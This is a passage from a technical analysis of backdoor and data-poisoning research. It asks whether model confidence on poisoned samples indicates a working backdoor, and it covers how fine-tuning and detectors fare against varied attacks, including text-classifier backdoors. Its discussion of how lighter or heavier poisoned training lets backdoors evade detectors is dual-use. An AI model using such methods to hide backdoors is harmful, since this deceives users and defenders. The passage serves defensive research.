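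*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin et al., 2023) found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, retraining only the network's last layer on clean data cut ASR to below 5%. At 1% and below, it had almost no effect, and fine-tuning the whole network often failed as well. The paper attributes this to the network's internal features. With a lot of poison, triggered images form their own group, which a new last layer can easily separate from the target class, whereas with little poison they are mixed in with clean images of that class.

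Heavily poisoned models are probably at least as confident on their poisoned samples as lightly poisoned ones, so confidence alone can't explain how long a backdoor lasts. But the results at low poisoning rates show a pattern that supports the fragility argument. The table sorts these results by ASR before fine-tuning. Blended overlays a faint pattern on the whole image, and SSBA uses a different trigger for each image. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

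| Attack and poisoning rate | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning the whole network | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% | 100% | 99.83% | 0.2% |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100% | 99.07% | 0.9% |
| Label-consistent, 0.5% | 100% | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Label-consistent, 1% | 99.16% | 94.83% | 4% |
| Blended, 1% | 98.12% | 82.36% | 16% |
| Blended, 0.5% | 92.46% | 75.99% | 18% |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.54% | 30.16% | 62% |
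| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.20% | 12.69% | 75% |

The weaker the attack was at the start, the larger the share of its successes that fine-tuning removed. The toy model behaves similarly. If fine-tuning lowers the trigger's contribution by 1, an ASR of 98% falls to 84%, and one of 50% falls to 16%. Min and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the evidence is thin. The two weakest cases use the same kind of trigger, which may be easy to remove for some other reason. The table also orders attacks by ASR, so it doesn't show what would happen to an attack with a high ASR but small margins.

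*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) likewise reports that ordinary fine-tuning removes backdoors only moderately well and fails against strong ones such as Blended.

A low ASR after fine-tuning doesn't mean the backdoor is gone, either. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that models defenders had cleaned to a low ASR quickly relearned the backdoor from very few poisoned samples. ASR counts only margins above zero, so it can't distinguish a trigger that contributes nothing from one that falls just short. In the toy model, a trigger worth 2 has an ASR of only 2%, but it is already half as strong as it needs to be to flip an average frog.

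### High confidence without a backdoor

Conversely, a model can be confident on its poisoned samples without responding to the trigger. This can happen in any clean-label attack that leaves the images' content intact, as with Turner and colleagues' patched but undistorted airplanes. If an image's content favours "airplane" by 4 logits, a model that has learned nothing about the patch is still 98% confident in the label.

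By contrast, the content of a patched frog image under a low-confidence attack counts against "airplane" by 4, and the trigger raises the margin to 0.20. Confidence is only 0.55, but the attack works because the trigger has added 4.2 to the margin. Ranking the two images by the trigger's contribution would correctly put the frog ahead of the harmless image, which has the higher confidence.

Another experiment by Turner and colleagues helps explain why mislabeled and correctly labeled poisoned images look so different. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and measured its loss on a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were patched and mislabeled. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas 300 random images would contain fewer than one on average. Since this classifier had never seen the trigger, it had low confidence in labels that contradicted the images.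 Correctly labeled, undistorted images of airplanes would not have unusually high loss.

### Detectors and the intensity of training

How far training continues after the attack succeeds also affects detectors that never see the poisoned samples. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) compares light, moderate and heavy training on poisoned data in text classifiers with two labels. The attacker trains the model and then publishes it, a setting that Wang and colleagues exclude from their claim.

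They tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for the trigger by following the gradient of the loss, and the third, a meta classifier, checks the model's weights for suspicious statistics. On a standard benchmark, these detectors detected between 69% and 81% of backdoored models. Lightly trained backdoors were harder to detect than moderately trained ones in 12 of 18 comparisons (two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors), and so were heavily trained ones. In one case the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

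The attacks were less successful after light training. Over the six combinations of dataset and trigger, ASR averaged 79% after light training, 87% after moderate training and 96% after heavy training. The eight-point drop from moderate to light training matters, but an attacker might accept it to avoid detection.

Yan and colleagues attribute the results for light training to the loss that remains when the true trigger is present. In one case study, this loss was about 0.6 after moderate training and 5.0 after light training. With two labels, a loss of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.55, although a few bad failures could raise the average loss, so confidence on the other inputs may be somewhat higher. Moderately trained models with this kind of trigger had ASRs of 90% and 98% on the two datasets. These backdoors would be reliable despite modest confidence on triggered inputs, in models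 whose training stopped soon after the trigger began to work.

The figure of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the ASRs for light training. With two labels, every success has a loss below 0.693. According to the paper's text, the case study used a hate-speech dataset, where the ASR was 91%. For the mean loss to reach 5.0, the remaining 9% would need an average loss of at least 48, which corresponds to a probability around $10^{-21}$. According to the plot's caption, the dataset was film reviews, where the ASR was 74%, and the failures would still need an average loss above 17. Perhaps the plotted model had a much lower ASR than the average, or the plot measures loss in some other way. Either way, the plot is better evidence that light training leaves a higher loss than it is evidence of the size of the difference.

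Heavy training hides a backdoor for a different reason. Yan and colleagues found that the model then barely reacts to anything but the exact trigger, so gradients can't guide a search towards it. The model's weights also move further from those of the models they used to train the meta classifier. A model can therefore be extremely confident on triggered inputs and still evade such detectors.

None of the three detectors ranks training samples by confidence, so these results don't test DTInspector. But they show that a detector's performance against backdoors planted with default settings may not predict its performance against others well, and Wang and colleagues tested DTInspector mostly on standard attacks.

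### Which readings survive an adaptive attacker?

High confidence on poisoned training samples doesn't guarantee that a backdoor attack will succeed, even without an adaptive attacker, because correctly labeled images can produce high confidence on their own. High confidence also isn't strictly necessary when a classifier returns the top class, since the target class only has to score highest. However, an adaptive attacker still needs the trigger to contribute enough to outweigh the rest of the image.

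Confidence may still be necessary to some degree for backdoors that also have to survive noise or fine-tuning. The amount needed depends on the size of the disturbance and the scale of the model's scores, and the available experiments don't establish a minimum.

The correlation reading still describes what happens when an attacker simply adds more poison, but a defender can't assume that it holds when an attacker is trying to break the correlation. Qi and colleagues' finding casts doubt on whether the comparison reading, which DTInspector relies on, holds under adaptive poisoning. The finding doesn't refute that reading, since samples that are hard to separate by their internal features could still differ in confidence.

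In one passage of their preprint, Wang and colleagues more cautiously write that an attack is "less likely" to be highly effective while confidence on poisoned data stays close to that on clean data. This fits the standard attacks they tested better than "requires" does. But the likelihood among standard attacks is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker knows the rule and chooses an attack because it is an exception.
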